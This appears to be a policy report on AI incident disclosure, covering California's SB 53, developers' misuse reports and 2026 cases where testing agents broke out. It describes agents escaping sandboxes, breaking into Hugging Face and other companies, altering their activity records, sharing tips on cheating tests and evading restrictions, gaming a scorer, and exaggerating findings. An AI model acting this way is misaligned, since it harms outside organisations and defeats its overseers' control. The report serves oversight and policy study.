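| 38 (10 June) | The gateway's maker releases a fix | Users get the fix and a short description of the flaw |
| 80 (22 July) | Larkfield asks to withhold the passage on its monitor | Cal OES receives the reasons |
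| 90 (1 August) | Full report | The cause and the response, with a note that one passage is missing and why |
| 180 (30 October) | The delay for the passage ends | The passage, unless Cal OES renews the delay in writing |

The confidentiality period starts when the incident is discovered, so Larkfield can't delay it. The clinics and the gateway's maker learn of the incident on the first day because they can act immediately.

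Larkfield might alter its first account to make itself look better before anyone else reads it. The public notice on day 7 could therefore include a hash of the account filed on day 3. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text, and changing even one letter produces a different code. Anthropic already publishes hashes of the flaws it has found and adds the details when the disclosure window closes, so readers can check that the details match. A hash would reveal a later change to Larkfield's account, but not a falsehood in the original.

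The software rules don't settle which deadline should apply to the gateway flaw. Project Zero and Anthropic switch to a seven-day deadline when attackers are using a flaw. The security company VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* does the same, and otherwise allows 120 days with no extensions. Larkfield's agent used the gateway flaw in a real intrusion, but Larkfield has stopped the agent and perhaps nobody else knows of the flaw, in which case the normal deadline would be reasonable. The short deadline may be safer because other copies of the model, or a rival's model, could soon find the same flaw. California would have to specify in the law which deadline applies.

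### Flaws without a fix date

Project Zero publishes a software flaw when the vendor declines to fix it. It has argued that such disclosures make little difference to attackers, because its reports usually describe one step of an attack and the other steps take considerable work. That argument doesn't apply to a jailbreak, where the wording of the request may be the entire attack and anyone can paste it into a model.

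Even strict schedules for disclosing software flaws allow extra time for slow repairs. Project Zero allowed it for Spectre and Meltdown, and Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure. If nobody knows how to repair a weakness in a model, a schedule can set a date for review instead of release, as in the last row of the table. An official could renew the secrecy indefinitely, but would have to give reasons each time.

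### Leaks during an embargo

Each person who receives a confidential warning may leak it, as the PHP maintainers discovered. By default, Project Zero refuses requests to share its reports with other affected organizations. It has seen such sharing lead to more leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. CERT/CC accepts more of this risk to warn operators of critical infrastructure.

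A schedule can limit the damage if it includes a rule for leaks. Silvanovich's policy lets Project Zero publish details that others have already made public. In the Larkfield example, Cal OES could publish the protective setting on 27 May because the gateway's maker had already prepared the advice. The cause of the flaw stayed secret for another two weeks. Without such a rule, officials might keep refusing to discuss a program that attackers already know about.

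### Extensions that become routine

Project Zero granted long exceptions to its disclosure deadline in only about one case in 200, but Anthropic has had more trouble keeping to its own deadline. About three weeks after the company launched a public list of its findings, VulnCheck counted ten that were still unpublished after 90 days, with 168 more due in the next month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were still unpublished after the deadline and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

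The leniency had a practical reason. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of fixes for 629. Many of the reports were recent, but publishing every flaw on schedule would still have exposed users to those that volunteer programmers had not yet fixed. California is unlikely to face thousands of AI incidents a year, so it has less excuse for missing release dates.

A deadline slips most easily when someone has to act to publish. Silvanovich wants Project Zero's policy to be simple enough for a computer to apply. Cal OES could likewise set each report to be published automatically unless a named official signed an extension, and could publish the number of extensions each year.

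### Victims who hear too late

A full report after 90 days is of little use to a dental patient whose records are already for sale. Known victims should therefore be told before the scheduled release, as the clinics were on the first day, even if nobody has established the cause yet.

Potential victims are harder to reach. Other companies ran the same gateway program, and for 24 days they didn't know they were exposed. Cal OES could have named the program in its notice on day 7. Willis thought naming a product was harmless, but he was thinking of flaws researchers had found in testing. If Cal OES had named the program after Larkfield's incident, attackers would also have learned that it had a flaw good enough for a real break-in, and AI tools could have helped them look for it.

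If the maker knew by 10 May of a setting that closed the gap, Cal OES should have named the program that day, because the gateway's owners could have acted on the warning. If there was no such setting and owners couldn't disconnect the program, knowing its name would have helped them little until the fix arrived on 10 June.

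## Developers' voluntary threat and misuse reports since 2024

Most of what the public has read about AI incidents comes from threat reports that developers publish voluntarily, with no legal deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic have described dozens of cases in these reports, which makes them a partial test of the concern that publishing details helps attackers.

### From February 2024 to October 2026

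On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had cut off five hacking groups linked to governments. Two were from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia, according to SecureWorld (2024). The groups had used AI to research targets, write scripts and avoid detection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reported that the models gave such groups only limited help.

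In May 2024, OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations, which are campaigns to sway public opinion by people who hide their identities. It published an election-year follow-up, *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), in October. In 2025, the company released collections of cases in February, June and October. The June collection, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), covered ten cases, including a job scam that probably came from Cambodia and comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines.

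Two other developers began publishing such reports in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's January report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, described attempts by scammers and state-aligned groups to misuse its Gemini models. Anthropic published its first report in March and more in August and November.

OpenAI published one more collection in February 2026 and then switched to reports that each covered a single theme. The June report was about Chinese operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, described accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. A report on Russian and Iranian operations followed in October. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) instead collected the company's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in one volume of more than 140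 pages.

Some large developers publish much less. Meta reports quarterly on abuse of its social networks, but as of late 2025 the Future of Life Institute had found no such reports on Meta's frontier models. xAI had not said whether it would publish any. For the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the Institute listed legal duties to report misuse to the authorities but no public reports.

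### How a case becomes a report

A case starts when the developer notices possible misuse. Anthropic uses automated safeguards and a dedicated team of investigators to find it. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging single exchanges with a model. A single request to translate a political comment is harmless, but 300 such requests from linked accounts may not be.

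The developer then bans the accounts. Banning the first one immediately alerts the people behind the others that somebody is watching, but waiting to find the rest lets the misuse continue. In its 2025 espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over ten days.

Investigators work out who is responsible from records that outsiders never see. In the Russian case of October 2026, the operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. They also discussed wages, hiring and firing at a supposed think tank, so OpenAI concluded that they probably ran it. OpenAI did not name a government agency.

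Next the developer decides whom to tell privately. Anthropic has said that it informs victims, authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so it may not inform every victim. The developer then chooses which cases to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the cases it published were the most notable and novel it had found, not typical misuse. Before publication, someone removes details that could help an attacker, expose a victim or reveal how the developer detects misuse. Readers usually don't see the rules for this editing.

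The developers rarely give exact dates for their bans. The table shows what can be worked out.

| Report | When the developer acted | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Over about three months | 30 May 2024 | Up to three months |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Second half of September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | About seven weeks |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Ten days to nine months |

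A lag of two or three months therefore seems common. It is much longer than the 15 days California allows for a confidential report of a critical safety incident, but much shorter than the wait for a yearly summary.

### OpenAI's first report on influence operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered five campaigns, including ones from Russia, China and Israel. Most usefully for outsiders, OpenAI identified the operator of the Israeli campaign as a company called Stoic. Stoic had used AI to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X and to invent people to post them. Some of its activity concerned elections in India.

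Meta also banned Stoic and sent it a cease-and-desist letter, KQED reported. This is about the best confirmation available in such a case, because Meta could see the fake accounts on its own networks without relying on OpenAI's records.

OpenAI's main conclusion, that its services had brought the campaigns no significant increase in audience, is harder to check. Anyone can count the likes on a public post, but nobody outside OpenAI could compare the posts' results with what they would have achieved without AI. The claim is still plausible. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, argued that AI helps people produce and translate content but doesn't help them reach an audience that will believe it.

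OpenAI kept the account records and was vague about its own actions. Dark Reading asked the company what exactly it does to disrupt the people running influence operations, but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. OpenAI clearly bans accounts, but a banned customer can try to open a new account or move to another company's model.

### Anthropic's report on an AI-run espionage campaign

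Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company noticed in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic called GTG-1002 and described as sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's Claude model to attack roughly 30 organizations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

The 13-page document describes the operation in six phases, from the choice of targets to the point where the attackers apparently passed their access on to other teams. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people intervened mainly to approve important steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for security firms. The document also reports that Claude often exaggerated its findings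 and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its work.

Anthropic did not name the victims but mentioned technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. It gave no internet addresses or other indicators of compromise, no exact prompts and no evidence for its attribution to China. Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, reported that analysts complained outsiders could not check the account without such indicators.

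The omission also limited the report's value for defence. A bank's security team could learn that such attacks were possible and how fast they moved, but it could not search its logs for this attacker. Anthropic advised security teams to experiment with AI for defence, which is reasonable advice with or without the incident.

Anthropic had some excuses for not publishing the indicators. The attackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools, so signatures of those tools would have falsely flagged many innocent security testers. Anthropic also shared information privately with affected organizations, authorities and industry partners, some of whom may have received the indicators. But the addresses the attackers used were still worth publishing after seven weeks, if only so that companies Anthropic had not identified as victims could check whether they had been attacked.

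### OpenAI's report on "false fronts"

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that used invented institutions and people. The Russian campaign ran the Social Research Center, supposedly a research platform on Latin America, through a fictitious woman named Mia Clark. The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to place articles about the US-Iran war.

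OpenAI published a good deal about the Iranian and Russian influence campaigns. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to reveal a plan to shut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the story. OpenAI linked to denials like this one and to fact-checks of other fakes, so readers could confirm that the false stories had spread. It rated the Russian campaign's impact at 5 on a scale of 1 to 6, higher than any campaign it had disrupted before.

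Readers have to take the link to Russia on trust, because OpenAI based it largely on the operators' conversations with ChatGPT, in which they drafted reports to a superior. These conversations were also the most valuable part of the case. Fact-checkers had already found some of the fakes, but nobody had previously attributed the campaigns to Russia (Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026)). OpenAI warned that the operators had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their boasts were poor evidence of success (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026)).

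OpenAI counted almost 100 articles under the Iranian operation's bylines but did not name the publications that ran them, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. This protected the editors for less than a day, because NPR named two of the outlets on 8 October. A day later, Langmoen looked into one of the invented journalists in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*. By the end of the month, Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, had traced the byline "Ervin B. Hoskins" to a small Florida newspaper, the website Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. Leaving out the publications' names hid very little because anyone can search for a published byline.

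Outsiders could use this report immediately. Editors could take down articles and check unknown freelancers more carefully. The people who did research for the Social Research Center apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and may have learned it from OpenAI. Exposure is the main defence against an influence operation, since a front is useless once everyone recognizes it. The Iranian articles that OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign had well over a year before readers were warned.

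### What critics object to

The complaint that reports lack indicators of compromise now seems somewhat weaker. Maier (2026), in *AI in the Crosshairs*, wrote that Anthropic's September 2026 report supplies them for each case, though he also saw limits to what anyone can learn from a company's reports on itself. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, noted that the report includes pieces of malicious code and prompts.

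The choice of cases is a more lasting problem. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives 40 pages to influence operations, 37 to cyberattacks and four to scams and fraud. Scams are presumably more common than state propaganda, but Anthropic selected cases partly for novelty, and scams are less novel. The page counts are a very misleading guide to how people misuse Claude. Anthropic warns readers about this, but the warning does not describe typical misuse.

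Cases are also hard to count because sources use different units. Malpedia, a threat catalogue run by the German research organization Fraunhofer, lists Anthropic's September 2026 report under 37 group designations. OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations by October 2026. In a separate study, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related misuse in the year to March 2026. One operation may use one account or hundreds, so these figures cannot be added together or compared. Even the number of reports is uncertain. Ortutay called the September 2026 report Anthropic's third since March 2025, but the company lists three earlier ones.

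Developers also name threat groups and operations differently, so a reader might not be able to tell whether two developers banned the same people. Microsoft calls a Chinese group Charcoal Typhoon, Anthropic numbers its groups, and OpenAI invents titles such as "Dark Clark" for operations.

Threat reports also serve as publicity. Anthropic called the 2025 espionage campaign a fundamental shift in how attackers use AI, and in the same document presented Claude as crucial for defence against such attacks. OpenAI has tended to play down its product's contribution. In October 2026 it wrote that the two campaigns resembled those from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. Either account could be correct, but both companies have a motive to alarm readers, because they sell security tools, and a motive to reassure them, because they worry about their reputations.

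The conflict of interest is clearest in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026. One group of Chinese accounts had generated comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Another spread false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in linking opposition to them with a foreign government. It described the debate itself as legitimate, and its account of the operations may be accurate. But readers can't find out whether OpenAI would have given the same attention to a covert campaign in favour of data centres.

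Ortutay also mentioned that Anthropic's September report came out while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and two days after one of its researchers resigned over safety concerns. The timing does not prove anything about motive, since a report that long takes months to prepare. Anthropic says it publishes its findings because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse and because they may help other developers recognize the same patterns.

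Some evidence supports the second part of that answer. In its October 2025 collection, OpenAI credited a public Anthropic report with helping it connect an operation to one it had already disrupted.

Little research examines these reports as a group. The Future of Life Institute lists which companies publish them but does not test the companies' claims. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts is closer to what researchers need because it covers a full year of bans in one category rather than a few striking cases. It found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they orchestrated the AI's work rather than for their technical skill. Aggregate reports are well suited to findings like this, which require hundreds of cases but no names. However, Anthropic was studying its own decisions, and the study can't include users the company failed to catch.

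### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

Some of what developers leave out of public reports may reach their competitors through the Frontier Model Forum. All the Forum's members have signed its information-sharing agreement, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates to March 2025. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

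A private channel makes sense because the same people use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described Chinese operators who seemed to have used both OpenAI's models and those of another American developer. The company's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that an operator may use different models at different points in the work. Each developer then sees only part of the operation, and an operator banned by one may just move to another.

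The agreement is narrower than the public reports because it covers only large risks to public safety and national security. It would probably apply to the espionage campaign, but probably not to the use of seven invented journalists to write about Iran.

Little is known about how much the Frontier Model Forum's members share. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, it spent the first year designing the sharing arrangements and putting them into practice. The clearest public example is from April 2026, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese competitors, according to a commentary titled *Frontier Model Forum*. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one, and companies that do it without permission get some of the benefit of an expensive model cheaply.

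The best-known use of the channel protects the members' own business, which is perhaps unsurprising. Each of the three loses money if a competitor copies its models, so each gains by pooling evidence. By contrast, a developer that tells its rivals about a failure of its own safeguards helps them and embarrasses itself. The agreement also permits that kind of sharing, and it may well happen, but outsiders cannot know whether it does because the arrangement is voluntary and private.

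The Forum doesn't present the channel as a substitute for reporting to governments. In an issue brief, Frontier Model Forum (2026) described information sharing as voluntary and often informal, among companies or between a company and a government. It described incident reporting as going one way, from industry to an authority, after the event and within a set period. The Forum also asked for clearer legal protections for those who share information.

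The private channel can't replace the public reports either, because it doesn't reach non-members such as a hospital that attackers have targeted with Claude or the editor of a small newspaper in Florida.

### Has publication helped attackers?

The critics above objected that Anthropic's 2025 report contained too little, and none of them complains that a threat report taught criminals something. After more than two and a half years of such reports, OpenAI and Anthropic are still publishing them, and Anthropic has added more technical detail. This is some evidence that the reports have not produced copycats, because a company embarrassed by copycats would have had a good reason to stop.

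These reports can't show that full disclosure is safe, because developers remove the most dangerous details before publishing them. In one of the September 2026 cases, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The company published the name of the virus and the general purpose of the research, which lets the public understand why Anthropic was worried without helping anyone do the work.

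Misuse is also the easiest kind of incident to publish safely, because the attackers already know their own method and there is often no software flaw left to fix. Reporting an unrepaired flaw or the exact wording of a jailbreak would be a harder test of developers' openness, but they have good reason not to publish such details.

Disclosure could cause one kind of harm that would be hard to detect. When OpenAI revealed that it had read the Russian operators' drafts to their superior, it warned every other operator against writing such drafts in ChatGPT. Some may since have moved to models that run on their own computers, where no developer can watch them. OpenAI would stop finding cases of this kind and could not easily tell whether the operators had switched models or stopped operating. This is Swire's surveillance exception, and it is a better argument for secrecy about detection methods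 than for secrecy about the cases themselves. In the October report, however, it was difficult to separate the case from the detection method, because the drafts were the evidence.

### Why these reports can't cover a developer's own failures

Threat reports describe misuse by outsiders whom the developer caught and banned. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it had disrupted the activity in each of its September 2026 cases. Such reports can't include operations that the developer never noticed, and readers can't tell from them how many it missed.

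Misuse reports give less attention to the developer's part in the misuse, even when it is important. Anthropic's 2025 document explains in some detail how GTG-1002 worked, but not when the campaign began or how many accounts it used. It attributes the late detection to the attackers' role-play, which kept them unnoticed for a while, and to the fact that each task looked legitimate on its own. Its section on the company's response lists improvements to detection but doesn't explain which safeguards had failed. A final report under the EU's Code of Practice would have to identify those safeguards, and this would probably be the most useful part for another developer trying to avoid the same failure.

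The cases in threat reports also barely overlap with those that state laws cover. Neither fake journalists nor a blocked grant application would be a critical safety incident under SB 53, and the espionage campaign would have counted only if it had caused catastrophic harm. The public may therefore learn nothing about the incidents that developers must report, even though it reads a good deal about events that no state requires anyone to report.

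Developers have published post-mortems of intrusions by their own agents, but their practice of writing threat reports does not guarantee that they will publish a post-mortem every time. A company gets some credit for exposing a Russian propaganda campaign, but it risks lawsuits and investigations if it admits that its own model deceived it.

Outsiders also have fewer ways to notice if such a report is missing or misleading. Meta could look for Stoic's accounts on its own networks, and journalists could search for Ervin B. Hoskins. But if a model misleads Larkfield's staff during internal testing, the only records are on Larkfield's computers.

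## How the 2026 intrusions by AI agents became public

Between January and July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations' computers while the companies were testing how well the agents could hack. No US law required either company to tell the public, but people learned of the intrusions from a victim, the developers, and strangers who found traces on the web.

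### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was not supposed to have open internet access. The agents got out through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet | No |
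| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board, and on-call staff let the test continue | No |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of Artifactory, and shuts it down | No |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | No |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | No |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown party's AI agents | Yes |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents and tells Hugging Face | No |
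| 21 July | OpenAI takes responsibility | Yes |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that its agents used accounts on four other services | Yes |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the events of May at Black Hat, a security conference | Yes |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a group of outside researchers publish separate reports | Yes |
| 4 September | Reuters reports another incident, on a German wiki | Yes |

Hugging Face, the victim, published first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described in general terms how the agents got in through a malicious dataset, a route the company had already closed. It advised users to replace their access tokens and said that Hugging Face had reported the incident to law enforcement. The company could not name a culprit because it did not know whose model the agents ran on.

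On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff investigating an alert about their own agents found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen an OpenAI address in its own investigation. OpenAI would probably have called Hugging Face about the credentials anyway, but it already knew from Hugging Face's notice that there was a break-in to explain.

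OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that it was responsible. KQED reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had also informed law enforcement and other authorities. One day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that, in a separate case, an unreleased model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. So the company was willing to publish embarrassing news quickly, at least once it understood what had happened.

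The first notice did not mention that an internal team had noticed the agents on the internet in late May, or that on-call staff had let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. Readers first learned of these warnings on 26 August. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have led it to respond earlier, and explained that the people handling the July outage did not know how significant the message board was.

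On 6 July, before the break-in, OpenAI told one outside company, JFrog, about a flaw in JFrog's program Artifactory. This was ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which covers the software flaw and not whoever found it. The tests restarted on 7 July, and on 8 July the agents reached the internet through a different weakness.

Hugging Face continued to publish more detail than OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of July Hugging Face released a 23-page post-mortem, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its notice. Fortune also reported that executives and researchers were pressing for more, and that on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found OpenAI's eventual 37-page report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code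 and evidence from its systems. This difference may recur, because a victim that has repaired its flaw can describe an attack without admitting much fault.

### The German wiki

On 4 September, Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) revealed an incident that OpenAI had not mentioned. Starting in May, agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German site about programming. They used it to trade tips on cheating in tests and evading OpenAI's restrictions.

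Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorized agents. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. The wiki's moderator had started deleting the pages in June. Site owners can evidently notice an AI incident and spend hours cleaning up after it without publicly connecting it to a developer.

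Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face incident. Others said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It also said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident.

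Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the story appeared and did not say when it had learned of it. The company argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing misbehaviour of this kind. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* quoted the company as saying it was "past time" to define one.

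OpenAI had a point about the missing standard, as its earlier statements show. On 28 July it wrote that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, and it gave Reuters much the same answer in September. Both statements may be accurate, since writing unwanted text on an open wiki is less serious than breaking into a system. But when disclosure is voluntary, the company decides which events are too minor to mention, and readers can't review that decision until someone else finds the event.

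### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's notice of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organizations on 27 July and the public on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

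The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that builds tests for it. Anthropic's Claude models had been told they had no internet access, but they did. In the worst case, a model looking for a fictional company attacked a real one with the same name. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published. Neither had noticed anything, so neither could have written a notice like Hugging Face's. The only evidence linking the events to Claude was in Anthropic's files.

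A fourth incident, from January, turned up after Anthropic discovered in August that its first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September. By then the company had widened the search from about 141,000 test records to 481 million records of many kinds, and had found nothing else as serious.

In September, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning failures to make a model behave as intended. The models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic had accepted that they believed this. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing. In a summary in the September post, Anthropic also reported that the model that attacked the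 company with the matching name had deleted records, which the July account did not mention.

OpenAI's first explanation also needed correcting. On 21 July it reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The outside researchers found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Despite these corrections, the early notices were not a mistake. Anthropic attributed its error partly to its wish to disclose quickly, but its victims needed to be told in July. Both companies could have published the dates and the damage first and explained the models' behavior later, as air-accident investigators do with causes.

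Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the tester, rather than the developer or a victim, made the incident public. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a test.

### Meta and Google

KQED warned in late July that Google, Meta and other developers might have incidents they had not disclosed. CNN reported in August that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's model had entered the systems of three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). Both developers confirmed the intrusions.

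### How long discovery and publication took

The table separates the time a developer needed to notice an incident from the time it then took for the public to hear.

| Incident | Start | Developer noticed | Public | Start to discovery | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's message board | 12 May | Late May | 5 August | About two weeks | About ten weeks |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days | 1 day |
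| German wiki | May | Weeks before 4 September, by Reuters' account | 4 September, by outsiders | Unknown | Weeks |
| Anthropic's first three | April, for the earliest | 24 July | 30 July | About three months, for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August or early September | 9 September | Over six months | Under six weeks |

OpenAI and Anthropic published their first notices within a week of learning that their agents had broken into someone else's computers. California gives developers 15 days to file even a confidential report. Anthropic had the two longest delays between an intrusion and its discovery. A filing deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened either delay, but the monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed to California in August might have.

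By contrast, people at OpenAI noticed the message board and the wiki but apparently did not treat either as something to disclose. A deadline would have helped only if the law had also made clear that such events must be reported. The table may also make the developers look better than they should, since it can include only incidents that became public.

### Did SB 53 require a report?

In July, working only from the first notices, Arnold and Llerena compared the Hugging Face intrusion with the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody had been hurt. The remaining category, a model's deception of its own developer, applies only if all three of its elements are present.

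| Element | Arnold and Llerena's view in July | Evidence published since |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | Possible, but nobody outside knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did | Agents researched how to alter their own activity records, and altered small parts of about 7% of those that outsiders examined |
| It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Arguably yes, because the test was meant to elicit hacking and not deception | No change |
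| The manner showed materially increased catastrophic risk | The hardest to satisfy, given the limited damage | OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence of what agents can do without proper safeguards |

KQED read the second element differently, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is stronger, because the exclusion covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer, and OpenAI did not design the test to find out whether its agents would deceive it.

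Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The evidence about altered records came out 16 days later. It considerably strengthens the case for the first element, although a lawyer for OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a test's scorer, which is not obviously a control or a monitor. The claim could still fail on the third element, a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is one of the dangers the law lists, but reasonable officials could differ on whether that showed such a risk.

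Arnold and Llerena mainly object that this requires information the reporting law is supposed to produce. A developer or an official often can't tell whether a model practised deception, or how much more dangerous it has become, until somebody has investigated. In this case, the best evidence of deception came from an investigation that no law required. Arnold and Llerena would instead have the duty depend on whether the government or the public would learn something about the risks from an event. An unexpected event, a sign of advanced hacking ability or a failure of safeguards could each be enough.

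Their test is vaguer than California's, and a cautious developer might report every odd result, but it would have covered the events of May. If OpenAI had been required to report agents that reached the internet without permission, and its team's observation around 26 May had counted as discovery, the 15-day deadline would have fallen around 10 June, a month before the break-in. If the alert of 27 June had counted as discovery instead, the deadline would have fallen on 12 July, during the break-in.

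Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. A spokesperson for Cal OES answered that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the statute fairly but does not explain why this incident should have fallen outside it.

California's confidentiality rules therefore had no effect in the Hugging Face intrusion, the most serious AI incident of the year, because Cal OES had no mandatory report to withhold, forward or summarize. The records exemption might not have protected even a voluntary report, and the first yearly summary could leave the intrusion out. Mission Local found that the law had not covered Anthropic's and Meta's incidents or the wiki either.

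The secrecy also makes it hard to tell how well the law works for incidents it does cover. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to examine how its agents had behaved. Their 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the source of the finding about the agents' motive. It also reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

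The researchers described the terms openly:

- OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later.
- The earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs were out of scope.
- Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, where the private version had more than a hundred.

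METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It also admitted that it worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this worry had affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

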